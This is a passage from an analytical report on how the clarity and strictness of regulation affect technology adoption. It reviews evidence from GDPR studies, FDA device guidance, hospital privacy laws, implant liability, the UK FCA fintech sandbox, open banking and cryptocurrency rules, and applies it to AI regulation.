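By contrast, a firm that rents a chatbot to draft leaflets needs no large store of personal data, and the supplier has already done the training. The GDPR could still raise the price of such tools or reduce the choice, but a rise in production costs of a fraction of a per cent would probably have little effect on the firm's decision to adopt one. The German results also suggest that the GDPR would do little to deter such a firm, because adopting a tool that competitors already use is more like the imitation that increased under the GDPR than the invention that declined.

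The website study suggests that legal risk may affect which provider's AI a firm buys more than whether it buys any. An employer worried about liability can choose a well-known provider with a large legal department, much as publishers kept using Google. Small AI providers could then lose customers even if total adoption didn't fall. Publishers can remove a supplier by deleting a few lines of code, but employers that must connect hiring software to their personnel records may be slower both to buy AI tools and to drop them.

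In the GDPR studies, firms also already had data and suppliers when the law arrived, and it gave them reasons to cut back. Most firms facing the AI Act's high-risk duties will be deciding whether to adopt a system, and people are often more cautious about a new purchase than an existing habit. But the AI Act's heaviest duties apply to a limited set of uses, while the GDPR applies to almost every employer because it covers staff records. The AI Act could therefore have a larger effect than the GDPR on the uses it covers, but a smaller effect on overall AI adoption.

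None of these studies covers a period after 2021, before generative AI became widespread. The most recent evidence on both data protection and AI is the *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), for which the UK government questioned 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. British data protection rules still largely match the GDPR. Among businesses that handle personal data, 46% agreed that the data regulator's guidance is clear and 9% disagreed. Of all businesses surveyed, 76% said the burden of complying with data protection law had stayed the same over the past year, 19% said it had grown, and 1% said it had shrunk.

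These answers suggest that firms can get used to a vague law without finding it any cheaper to obey. But their experience with data protection in general doesn't seem to settle their questions about AI. In the same survey, 53% knew of regulators' guidance on AI and only 19% found it clear. Yet 41% of businesses that handle digital data were using AI, as were 82% of the large ones, so many firms had evidently gone ahead without clear guidance. These percentages don't show whether the others were waiting for it or had no use for AI.

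## What happened in medicine, where clarity can be measured apart from strictness?

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes guidance on how to test a heart valve, the legal standard stays the same. A manufacturer must still show that its valve is safe and effective, but now it knows which data the agency wants. Because the publication date is recorded, researchers can compare approvals before and after it. American legislatures have also changed medical privacy and liability law at known dates, but those changes usually affected both what the law required and how clear it was.

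### Approval times before and after guidance

*Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared how long medical devices approved from 1977 to 2007 spent in the FDA's approval process. The first device in a new product category took 7.2 months (34%) longer than the second, which implies about 28 months for the first and 21 for the second. Earlier research on drugs had found that the first entrants were approved faster than later ones.

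Stern estimates the cost of the delay at 7% or more of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, which describes an earlier version of the research, the delay also uses up 16% to 21% of the time that the first company to sell a device can expect to have the market to itself.

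Approval of a pioneering device could be slow because reviewers don't understand the technology, or because nobody has settled how a firm should test it and what the application should contain. Both are usually true of a new kind of device, but the FDA sometimes creates a new product category for technology it already knows well. It first approved implantable defibrillators, which shock the heart back into rhythm, in 1983. From 1998, some modified versions received a new product code. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports that these versions still had the delay typical of pioneering devices, although the agency had 15 years of experience with defibrillators. Across all the devices, Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was.

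The FDA's guidance provides a more direct test. For nine types of device, the agency published documents explaining what an application should contain and how reviewers would evaluate it. Approval times for later entrants then fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, nearly as much as pioneers typically lost. The reduction ranged from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 months for drug-eluting stents, the mesh tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug.

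This comes closer to isolating the effect of clarity than any of the research on AI laws or the GDPR, because guidance can explain how to meet a standard without lowering it. The main weakness is that the FDA chooses when to publish. It tends to know what to write only after it has handled a few applications, and by then its reviewers and the industry would probably have become faster even without guidance. Some of the 40% may therefore come from experience. A guidance document can also drop a test that reviewers used to request, which makes the rule milder as well as clearer.

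Faster approval doesn't necessarily mean more innovation or more use. If guidance leads a firm to run a longer clinical trial before it applies, the device may reach hospitals no sooner. Approval times also cover only devices that the FDA approved, so they leave out firms that gave up because they couldn't tell what the agency wanted.

Stern's evidence on small firms suggests what those missing firms might look like. In the 2014 version of the study, the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among the firms that followed them. This fits the idea that unclear procedures deter firms with little money. But small firms might avoid going first even under perfectly clear rules, for instance because they can't afford to teach surgeons how to use an unfamiliar device.

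A regulator's publication can also leave firms less certain than before. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* examines nanomedicine, the medical use of extremely small particles, around the FDA's 2007 report on how it would approach the field. The study found that regulatory uncertainty slowed the move from research to technical applications, especially for emerging topics. A report on an agency's general approach may show a manufacturer little more than that rules are coming, while guidance on stents specifies what to submit.

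Making rules less strict can also have large effects. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied occasions when the FDA loosened its requirements for some types of device but not others. Among firms that had never submitted a device, the change Rogers calls down-regulation raised entry by 600%, and the one Rogers calls deregulation raised it by 72%. The 600% increase may represent few firms, since a category that went from one newcomer a year to seven would show the same rise. According to the 2023 version, the rise in new technology was greatest among small and inexperienced firms, the same kind that Stern found were reluctant to go first. These studies don't show whether clarity or strictness has the larger effect, because Stern measured months of review and Rogers counted firms. But Rogers' results suggest that strictness matters to firms too.

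### Privacy laws and electronic records

A hospital choosing software for its patient records is more like an employer buying AI than an inventor of heart valves is. In *Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion*, a 2008 draft of an article published in 2009, Miller and Tucker studied 2,910 American hospitals up to 2005. By 2002, about half the states had privacy laws that restricted hospitals from disclosing a patient's information to outsiders without the patient's permission.

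Such a law could speed or slow adoption. Patients might accept electronic records more readily if the law protected them. But much of the records' value comes from sharing them, which the law could restrict. An emergency doctor can look up an unconscious patient's allergies only if another hospital holds compatible records and is free to send them.

In a plain comparison, hospitals in states with privacy laws were slightly more likely to have adopted electronic records. Miller and Tucker suspected that this was misleading, because a state with wealthy, well-organised patients may have both stricter privacy laws and more modern hospitals. They therefore used instruments, as Cette and colleagues did in their study of European industries. The instruments measured a state's preference for privacy by how many residents had joined the national "Do Not Call" list to stop telemarketing and whether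 the state had resisted a federal law on identity documents. Using only the differences in privacy law that these measures could predict, they estimated that a privacy law reduced adoption by 24%. Health Imaging reports the same figure for the article published in *Management Science*, equivalent to 11% in each three-year period.

The laws probably had this effect by making hospitals less responsive to their neighbours' adoption. In the draft, Miller and Tucker found that in states without a hospital privacy law, each additional hospital that adopted electronic records raised a neighbouring hospital's probability of adopting by about 7%. They found no such effect in states with a law, where hospitals were also less influenced by whether their neighbours had systems that could exchange data easily. As a check, they looked at software that monitors patients in intensive care, which hospitals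 rarely use to share data. Privacy laws had no statistically significant effect on its adoption, though the estimate was imprecise.

The 24% estimate depends heavily on the instruments; without them, it is slightly positive. If people who dislike telemarketing also distrust electronic records, hospitals in their states might have held back even without a privacy law, and the method would wrongly attribute this to the law. Miller and Tucker also estimated the effect from 19 changes in state law over time. Adoption by neighbouring hospitals again had less influence where a law applied, but the law's separate effect on adoption was not statistically significant.

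The researchers compared laws they judged strong with ones they judged weak and found no significant difference, but they didn't grade the laws by clarity. Still, hospitals in states with one of these laws had an explicit statutory rule that hospitals elsewhere lacked, so the laws may well have made the rules clearer as well as stricter. If the 24% is right, any added clarity wasn't enough to offset the limits on what hospitals could share.

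But we shouldn't assume the effect would be the same size for AI. An employer's hiring software is useful whether or not other employers buy the same product, so a privacy law couldn't reduce its value by cutting it off from other employers' systems. Hospitals were also making a longer commitment than most users of AI. They replaced only 2.4% of their record systems, so they had more reason to hesitate than a firm subscribing to a chatbot.

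### When consent rules came with money

Adjerid, Acquisti and colleagues (2016), in *The Impact of Privacy Regulation and Technology Incentives*, studied the organisations that hospitals and doctors set up to share electronic records, known as health information exchanges. Some states had offered incentives to create them, usually funding. Some had passed privacy rules, and some had done both. The researchers used half-yearly data from 2004 to 2009 to compare how likely local health care markets were to have an exchange under each approach. Simmons (2016), in *Privacy Regulation Can Improve Technology Adoption in Health Care*, a university's summary of the study, gives these results:

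| State law | Effect on health information exchanges |
|---|---|
| Incentives and a requirement for patients' consent | 11% net increase in the likelihood of an operational exchange |
| Incentives and privacy rules without a consent requirement | No net increase |
| Incentives alone | No measurable gain |
| Privacy rules alone | Negative |

The result in the last row matches what Miller and Tucker found when they studied privacy laws without looking at incentives. More surprisingly, financial incentives had no measurable effect unless the state also required consent. A consent requirement is strict, because someone has to ask patients and record their answers, yet it was associated with more data sharing.

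Adjerid and colleagues found that exchanges in states with both policies reported fewer difficulties over privacy, which suggests that trust played a part. Patients and doctors may have objected less once nobody could share a record without permission. Clarity could also have helped, since a consent rule specifies when a hospital may lawfully send a record. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and both could apply.

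Its main weakness is that states chose their own policies. States that adopted both a funding programme and a consent rule may have been those where hospitals were already keen to share records, which could account for some of the 11%. Each row of the table also depends on a modest number of states, because only 25 states and the District of Columbia had passed any law of these kinds by early 2016.

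The outcome also measures adoption only partly, because an exchange counts as operational when it is carrying information, however few of the local hospitals take part. *Opt-In Consent Policies*, a later study of hospitals, found a problem that the count of exchanges could miss. Hospitals in states that required patients to opt in reported more regulatory barriers than hospitals in states that assumed consent, but only among the less technologically advanced hospitals. Presumably the others had software that could record patients' choices, in which case the consent rule worked like a fixed compliance cost that weaker organisations found harder to bear.

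### The supplier that won in court and still left

In the 1980s, DuPont sold a polymer to Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the material, and DuPont earned a few thousand dollars in total. Then the implants began to break up inside patients. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in 1990, and patients filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont instead. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation lasted ten years and cost the company more than $40 million.

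DuPont responded by refusing to sell materials for any permanent implant. Other large suppliers also withdrew, some after similar lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, measured what this did to invention. The details come from their 2019 working paper, which covers 46,645 American patents for medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It compares types of implant with other medical devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy, leaving out jaw and breast implants because their own failures could explain a decline. After 1990, the average category of implant technology had 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 it would otherwise have had:

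0.56 / 1.54 ≈ 36%.

Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants fell by about half relative to other high-risk devices, although that estimate is less precise. Some firms may have moved their research from implants to other devices, which would exaggerate the gap. But Galasso and Luo calculate that such shifts explain at most 17% of the fall in patents.

A general fear of implants among patients doesn't seem to explain the decline in patents. American firms' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which sold to many of the same patients and could more easily buy materials outside the United States. Hospital records for 32 procedures also show no significant drop in operations involving implants. So surgeons kept using existing implants while companies invented fewer new ones, a decline that a study of adoption alone would have largely missed.

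Congress intervened in 1998 with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act. It shields companies that supply implant materials from liability, as long as the material isn't defective and the supplier takes no part in designing, testing or making the implant. Within four or five years, implant patents by American firms had recovered to their earlier level relative to other devices.

The Act relaxed the law for suppliers less than it appears to. Long-standing court doctrines already protected companies that sold general-purpose materials, as DuPont's unbroken record at trial suggests. The Act let a supplier ask the court to dismiss the case early, instead of arguing for years. By 2016, suppliers had invoked it in five cases and won all of them. Suppliers could already expect to win, so the Act's effect was to make winning quicker and more certain.

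It also made that result much cheaper, so clarity alone doesn't explain the recovery. Even a supplier certain of winning would have had no reason to sell a few thousand dollars' worth of polymer if it had to spend $40 million on lawyers to win. Galasso and Luo don't try to separate the size of the risk from the uncertainty about it, because the lawsuits increased both.

They also describe the evidence on the Act as only suggestive. Implant makers had spent the 1990s finding other suppliers and offering to pay the remaining suppliers' legal costs, so patenting might have recovered without the Act. The difference between the period after the Act and the shortage years is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.086).

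Implant patents returned to their normal level after 1998 and stayed there. If inventors had only been waiting for the law to settle, their postponed projects should have pushed patents above that level for a while. The inventions of the intervening years were therefore probably lost, which suggests that settling the law late can do lasting harm even if the law is eventually good.

Liability doesn't always have this effect. Galasso and Luo describe an older study in which large American firms with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research, possibly to make their products safer. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, their own later study of device makers, found that lawsuits reduced the number of new products from the firms being sued and from others selling the same kind of device. Patenting didn't slow down, and other types of device were unaffected.

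The implant case was unusual because the polymer suppliers had the most to lose from lawsuits but earned very little from implants, about 0.005% of what they earned from other industries. Galasso and Luo expect the same problem wherever a large company sells a general-purpose input to many small firms that could go bankrupt and leave it facing the lawsuits. They name AI as a likely example. A start-up that builds hiring software on a large company's AI model is in roughly Vitek's position. If job applicants began suing the model's provider, it could forbid customers to use the model for hiring and lose little revenue. Employers would then have fewer products to choose from, regardless of the rules that applied to employers themselves.

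### AI devices and the FDA's newer guidance

Researchers should be able to repeat Stern's test with medical AI. A hospital's patients and scanners change, so software that reads scans can become less accurate unless its maker retrains it. For years, makers had no settled procedure for getting approval to retrain their software repeatedly. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024). Under this guidance, a maker can submit a plan for future changes along with the device.

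Makers rarely retrained their devices' models before the guidance was final. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) searched FDA records and found only six devices whose makers had reported retraining the model, although the agency had approved more than 500 submissions for AI devices by 2022. Unclear procedure may have been the obstacle, but makers may also have lacked new data or seen no commercial reason to improve a product that was already selling.

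If procedure was the main problem, retraining should have become much more common since December 2024. There seems to be no sound study yet of whether it has, or of whether the guidance has led hospitals to use more AI.

The number of new AI devices has grown, but the increase began well before the 2023 draft guidance. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* counts 331 FDA authorisations in 2025, the first full year after the final guidance, and its totals imply an average of about 230 in each of the two years before. In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the yearly average rose from 47.5 in 2016–2019 to 135 in 2020–2022, and then to 279 between January 2023 and June 2026. The rate nearly tripled before the draft and doubled afterwards, although the later increase was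 larger in absolute terms. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without the guidance, and the years just before the draft aren't a clean baseline because they followed earlier FDA efforts in 2019 and 2021.

Stern's 40% can't simply be applied to these devices, either. Of the 1,614 authorisations up to June 2026, 96% came through a route for products that resemble something already on the market. Only 21 came through premarket approval, the demanding process for high-risk devices where Stern found the long delays. Most makers of medical AI have therefore never been pioneers in Stern's sense, and guidance had less delay to remove.

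## Did sandboxes and tailored licences help fintech grow?

FDA guidance is open to every manufacturer, but financial regulators often advise one firm at a time through a regulatory sandbox. In a sandbox, selected firms test a product under supervision, with guidance or eased rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first one to applicants in 2016. Most applicants were fintech companies, which sell financial services built on new technology. By 2021 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022).

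### A money-transfer firm in the UK sandbox

One early participant wanted to send money from Britain to South Africa by converting pounds into a digital currency and then into rand. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes the test without naming the firm.

To enter the FCA's sandbox, a firm had to show that its product was genuinely new, would benefit consumers, needed the sandbox and was ready to test. The FCA accepted 50 of the 146 applicants to the first two cohorts, each of which had a six-month test period. Each firm got a case officer, who explained how the rules applied to its product and helped design the test.

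Most start-ups then received a restricted authorisation, which let them serve customers only up to the volume in their testing plan. The FCA could also waive a rule, give a firm individual guidance, or promise not to take enforcement action. In return, it required many of the firms testing transfers by digital currency to guarantee customers a full refund if their money went missing. Every firm also needed a plan for closing the test early without harming its customers.

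All the transfers to South Africa arrived within an hour, and the firm's best rates were between 5% and 50% cheaper than the best alternative. At the end of a test, a firm writes a final report and leaves the sandbox. If it wants to carry on, it can apply to have the restrictions lifted.

In the sandbox, the case officer's advice makes the rules clearer, a waiver makes them less strict, and a refund guarantee makes them stricter. A study of firms that went through the sandbox therefore measures the combined effect of these changes.

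The same firm might not be accepted into the sandbox today. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* lists ordinary money-transfer models among the conventional products the FCA is less likely to support. Its *Innovation Insights* puts the acceptance rate at 13% for 2025, compared with 34% in the first two cohorts. A decision takes about 10 to 15 weeks.

### Capital raised after entry

The FCA reported that at least 40% of the firms that completed tests in the sandbox's first cohort received investment during or after testing. That figure doesn't show what the sandbox contributed, because the FCA had picked promising firms that might have found investors anyway.

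*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by comparing sandbox firms with each other. For example, it compares a start-up that entered in November 2016 with one that entered in April 2019. The FCA eventually selected both, but in 2017 only the first had been in the sandbox. If the first start-up's fundraising rises in 2017 relative to the second's, the FCA's ability to pick good firms doesn't explain the increase.

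The study covers 56 firms in five cohorts. After entry, they raised about 15% more capital than firms that hadn't entered yet, or roughly $700,000 at the average deal size. The chance that a firm raised money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, about half the average of 6.1%. Before entry, early entrants' fundraising had not been growing faster than later entrants'. Cornelli and colleagues got almost the same result, 15.1%, when they compared 54 sandbox firms with 158 similar fintechs that never entered. In the published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues also found that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and to patent.

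The 15% estimate is less reliable than it looks. A firm raised nothing in most quarters, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined, so the researchers added 1 to every amount before taking logarithms. This makes the size of the estimate depend on whether they count in dollars or in millions. The 3.1-point rise doesn't have this problem.

A more basic worry is that some of the increase may come from firms reaching the stage where they would have raised money anyway. The FCA admits firms only when they are ready to test, and a firm about to launch a product is usually looking for money. A start-up that entered in 2019 probably wasn't at that stage in 2017. The absence of an earlier trend doesn't rule this out, since firms reach that stage at about the time they enter.

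Hellmann and colleagues matched 38 sandbox firms with 38 other start-ups of the same age and industry. The sandbox firms were 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise money in a given quarter, but their chances didn't improve significantly after they entered the sandbox. They conclude that the sandbox mostly picks better firms.

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Hellmann and colleagues estimated a change of −1.4 points after entry, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8 to 6. That range includes the 3.1 points that Cornelli and colleagues found, so Hellmann and colleagues' study may have been too small to detect a real effect.

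### Clarity, endorsement or selection?

If the gain in funding is real, investors could be responding to a clearer legal position, or to a regulator having reviewed and admitted the firm.

The timing suggests that investors treated entry to the sandbox as an endorsement. Cornelli and colleagues found the strongest effect in the first two quarters after entry, when most firms were still running their tests and had no results for investors to react to. The effect had faded after about two years. It was larger for firms less than five years old, and it came with more first-time and American investors, who know least about a firm and have most use for someone else's judgment.

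But American investors also know less about British financial law. After the GDPR took effect, they relied more on European partners when investing in European start-ups, and a place in a sandbox may reassure them in a similar way.

The best evidence that clarity helped is that firms gained less from the sandbox if their chief executive had a background in law or finance. Cornelli and colleagues infer that these chief executives needed less advice from a case officer. That is plausible, but a former banker may also be better known to investors and so need the FCA's endorsement less. The comparison also rests on a small number of chief executives, because the main sample had only 56 firms.

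The FCA tells applicants to avoid "applications seeking endorsement rather than regulatory engagement", presumably because it receives many of them.

The sandbox didn't make the rules easy to read, either. In a survey by Deloitte and the trade body Innovate Finance, reported in Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?*, a majority of sandbox participants found the authorisation process daunting, including having to interpret the FCA's handbook. Start-ups new to financial regulation struggled most. Case officers help individual firms through the handbook, but they don't make it any simpler for the firms that follow.

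Another FCA service, Innovation Pathways, comes closer to offering clarity alone, because it tells firms how the rules would apply to a planned product without a live test. An Australian company, moneyGPS, asked whether its digital guidance tool would need permission in the UK. After the FCA answered informally, the company decided what to offer and chose to enter the market through a partner. Nobody seems to have studied whether firms that get such answers raise more money or launch sooner, though such a study would test the effect of clarity better than studies of the sandbox do.

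Two newer policies also differ in how much they change the rules. The FCA (2025) told more than 200 firms that it was "minded to approve" them before making a formal decision, which gave them more certainty without changing the requirements. The regime proposed in the UK government's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* would relax the requirements by letting early-stage firms do a limited amount of regulated business for a limited time before they meet all the conditions for a full licence.

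Selection probably explains much of the difference between sandbox firms and other start-ups, and endorsement probably explains much of the quick jump in funding. Regulatory clarity may well have helped, but neither study measures its effect.

### Did firms outside the sandbox gain?

Even if the estimates are right, the direct effect on the industry was small. If each of the 118 firms in the first five cohorts raised an extra $700,000, the total would be

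118 × $700,000 ≈ $83 million.

Venture investors put about £3.8 billion into British companies in 2016 alone. To make a real difference to British fintech, the sandbox would have had to help firms that never entered it.

Hellmann and colleagues describe one way this could happen. The first regulated British platform for equity crowdfunding, where the public buys small stakes in start-ups, agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Anyone who later started a similar platform knew that the FCA would probably accept the same method, and could use it without paying to develop it as the first firm had.

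To look for such effects, Hellmann and colleagues counted new high-growth start-ups in each industry, leaving out the sandbox firms. Each firm's entry into the sandbox was followed by about 9% more new start-ups in its industry two quarters later and 6% more three quarters later. The number raising money was 4% higher after four quarters. Results for the other quarters, before and after entry, were not significant.

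A 9% increase is hard to believe because the study defines industries so broadly. Sandbox firms' most common official categories were "other information technology" and "computer programming", which include many companies with no connection to finance. The industries with at least one sandbox firm contained about half of all the high-growth start-ups in the data. Admitting one fintech to a test scheme is very unlikely to lead to 9% more programming companies. More likely, sandbox entries happened to come shortly before busy periods for technology start-ups in general. The study is therefore weak evidence for spillovers, though they may exist.

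### Open banking and the right to use a bank's data

Open banking rules let customers share their bank records with other companies, such as lenders or budgeting apps. In most countries that have decided whether sharing is mandatory, banks must share the data if the customer asks. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2024), in *Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, looked for these policies in 168 countries and found that 49 had adopted them by October 2021.

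They then compared venture investment in fintech before and after adoption in 21 countries with good investment data from 2011 to 2021. Deals rose by about 36% and the money invested more than doubled. For the median country, that meant about seven more deals and $125 million more a year. Before adoption, investment hadn't been rising faster in the adopting countries. After adoption, it didn't rise significantly for cryptocurrency and other digital asset firms, which have little use for bank records, so a general boom in financial technology is a less likely explanation for the increase.

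Babina and colleagues attribute the suddenness of the increase partly to the end of uncertainty about when the rules would pass, which allowed investors who had been waiting to act. But fintechs gained because the rules forced banks to share data, so certainty alone wasn't enough. A similar AI rule might require providers to give employers the test results they need to judge hiring software. This would burden providers but could still lead more employers to buy the software.

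About half of the 21 countries adopted open banking through the same European directive, so the sample provides less evidence than 21 separate decisions would. For this reason, Babina and colleagues give those countries the combined weight of a single country. Other developments in European fintech around that time could affect the estimate.

Investment in fintechs also differs from ordinary businesses' use of their products, since a start-up can raise millions and never find customers. Babina and colleagues have some evidence on use, from a British scheme that began in 2017. It required the nine largest banks to share data on business customers who agreed, but only for businesses with annual sales below £25 million. The researchers compared businesses above and below that threshold.

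After the scheme began, the smaller businesses became 1.4 percentage points more likely to start borrowing from a new lender in a given year, an increase of about a quarter on the average of 5.3%. The gain came mainly from lenders other than banks, and only among customers of the nine banks that had to share. Businesses that had never borrowed did not benefit. The scheme gave new lenders more information about borrowers, and the businesses in the comparison had sales of at least £10 million, so this result isn't evidence that clearer law led small firms to try something new.

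### How cryptocurrency prices reacted to rules

Prices can show within hours what investors think of a rule. In *Regulating cryptocurrencies*, Auer and Claessens (2018) measured how the price of bitcoin moved around each of 151 news reports about regulation from January 2015 to June 2018. In March 2017, for instance, the price fell by 16% in five minutes after American regulators refused to let an exchange list a bitcoin fund.

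That was an extreme case. On average, the price rose by 1.5% in the 24 hours around favourable news and fell by 3.1% around unfavourable news. The kind of rule mattered a great deal:

| News | Price of bitcoin |
|---|---|
| A general ban | Fell sharply |
| Treatment as securities, under the strict law for investments such as shares | Fell |
| A legal framework designed for cryptocurrencies | Rose |
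| A general warning to the public | No significant change |

Auer and Claessens conclude that investors wanted a defined legal status with light rules. The fall in prices after news of bans shows that clarity isn't enough by itself, since a ban is a very clear rule. Investors also disliked the prospect of treatment as securities, even though it would have settled a legal question.

The rise after news of tailored frameworks is harder to interpret. Such frameworks define what is allowed, but they are also usually milder than securities law. Investors may have been pleased to know the rules, or relieved that the rules weren't stricter. To separate these explanations, we would need news of a framework that was as strict as investors already expected. The study's general scoring doesn't separate them, because it gives "tougher or more sharply defined regulation" a single score.

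Use of cryptocurrencies moved in the same direction as prices. When the news was unfavourable, the number of transactions and active addresses tended to fall over the following month. But many of those users were speculators, who react to prices as well as to law.

The EU and the United States have since passed tailored laws. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation, which has applied since 2024, covers stablecoins (digital tokens meant to keep the value of an ordinary currency), among other things. The American GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, created a licence for stablecoin issuers.

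Exchanges including Binance stopped offering trading in USDT, the largest stablecoin, to European customers because its issuer was not authorised under the new European law. Businesses that wanted to hold a stablecoin could now tell which ones were lawful, but they had fewer to choose from.

The investment figures for 2025 don't show a rush into stablecoins either. According to *Innovation Insights*, stablecoins attracted attention worldwide but little large-scale investment. Cryptocurrency and blockchain companies as a whole did better, and the FCA thinks clearer rules may be part of the reason, though it notes that a relatively large number of them closed. The American law had not yet taken effect in 2025, and the figures don't compare investment with what would have happened without the new laws.

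A new licence can also lead firms to seek clarity about the rules. Payments and digital asset firms made 35% of the 2025 applications to the Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, the largest share of any sector. Most of these firms wanted to understand their regulatory position before the UK's licensing system for crypto firms opened to applications in September 2026.

### Clarifying old rules for AI in finance

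Britain's financial regulators have not written a separate rulebook for AI. The FCA has said it doesn't plan extra rules and will rely on existing ones, such as the Consumer Duty. The Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers, set out their plans in a letter to ministers on 1 April 2026 (Breeden and Woods, 2026, *The Bank Of England And The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's Response*). According to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services*, the plans for the year include more discussion of AI between supervisors and firms, another survey of adoption, and work with other regulators on good practice, none of which is a new rule.

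This attempts to add clarity without adding duties, like the FDA's guidance on heart valves and stents. It may address the smaller of the industry's complaints, since more firms told the Bank and the FCA in 2024 that rules were burdensome than that they were unclear. Advice given in private meetings also helps only the firm that receives it. A bank told that its supervisor will give AI risks "increased focus" may reasonably expect tougher enforcement of the existing rules.

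The FCA also runs AI Live Testing, in which firms test AI systems in real markets while the regulator advises them on how its rules apply. The first group started in late 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. These are established banks using AI in their own business, so the scheme is more relevant to adoption than a sandbox for start-ups. A useful evaluation would compare how soon participants and similar banks outside the scheme move the same kind of AI system from trial to general use, but no such study seems to exist yet.

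Start-ups still use the older routes, the Regulatory Sandbox and Innovation Pathways, and AI featured in 31% of the 2025 applications to them. Count Finance tested an app that gives fully automated financial advice, and Bourn AI tested a system for assessing small businesses that want to borrow against unpaid invoices. Amplifi, which uses AI to make financial disclosures easier to understand, raised about £2.7 million after taking part in FCA schemes. The FCA chose these cases for its own report, so they don't show how common such outcomes are.

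The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox, the most popular scheme, received 132 applications in 2025 and accepted 17% of them, or about 22. It provides shared data and AI tools for experiments but little legal help, so a firm that gains from it may have needed computing power more than legal advice.

The AI Act requires every EU country to have an AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. The 2026 amendment moved the deadline from August 2026 to August 2027. A provider that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act for what it does in the sandbox, although it remains liable if its system harms someone. The provider leaves with a report it can use as evidence of compliance. An employer choosing hiring software might value that report as much as investors seem to have valued a place in the FCA's scheme.

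Spain chose 12 high-risk systems for a pilot in 2025, ahead of the deadline. It then published guides to the Act's requirements, which also give those outside the pilot the benefit of clarity. There are no sound estimates yet of whether the pilot led to more funding, earlier launches or wider use.

A country that uses all the time allowed will open its sandbox in August 2027. A provider of hiring software that entered then for a six-month test, the usual length in Britain, would finish in February 2028, two months after its duties under the Act begin.

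## Must safety rules cost competitiveness?

Governments set up sandboxes partly because they worry that AI rules will leave their own firms behind foreign rivals. The worry usually rests on an argument in four steps:

1. Safety rules make AI more expensive, or delay it.
2. Businesses use less of an AI product that costs more or arrives later.
3. Businesses that use less AI are less productive than rivals that use more.
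4. A country that regulates AI therefore falls behind countries that don't.

Each step is plausible, but the size of the loss depends on all of them together. If a rule raises the price of AI by 1%, and businesses therefore use 1% less of it, the country loses about 1% of what AI adds to its productivity. The argument is persuasive only if the cost or delay is large, or if a small drop in AI use does a lot of damage.

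### Three versions of the argument

President Trump put the case most broadly in an executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He argued that the United States is in a race with its adversaries and can win only if its AI companies are free of "cumbersome regulation". He mainly targeted state law, because 50 states can write 50 different sets of rules, which he thinks would be hardest on start-ups. He wants a single "minimally burdensome" national standard instead.

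The economist Jon Hartley is more concerned with ordinary businesses. In *AI regulation is coming to your state*, he reports that lawmakers in 45 states had introduced 1,561 AI bills by March 2026. A start-up with a customer service tool might face dozens of conflicting definitions and duties, depending on where its users live. Large companies can afford the lawyers, so the complexity protects them from new competitors. Hartley thinks existing law on fraud and discrimination already covers most of the harms, and that waiting a few years to regulate would do little harm.

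Firms might have to watch the 1,561 bills, but most bills never become law. California, one of the most active states, enacted 24 AI laws in two years. Relying on existing law can also prolong uncertainty, which Hartley leaves out. The case against Workday had left employers without a firm answer about hiring software for three years.

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the European version of the argument in a 2024 report for the European Commission. Labour productivity in the EU was about 95% of the American level in 1995 and has since fallen below 80%, mainly because Europe has a weak technology sector. Draghi partly blames regulation, and counts about 100 laws on technology and more than 270 regulators. But he also blames scarce venture capital, expensive energy and a market still divided along national lines. Much of the gap opened before the GDPR took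 effect in 2018, and the AI Act came later, so neither law can explain most of it.

In a September 2025 speech, Draghi called the AI Act a source of uncertainty and asked for a pause in its high-risk rules. The EU postponed them, but only after eight months in which firms did not know whether it would.

### Laws for the largest developers

The best-known AI safety laws apply to companies that develop the most capable models, so an employer that buys hiring software has no duties under them.

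California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a report when they release a new model of this size and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's governor negotiated changes that made the state's RAISE Act similar to SB 53 before signing it in December 2025. It is due to take effect in January 2027.

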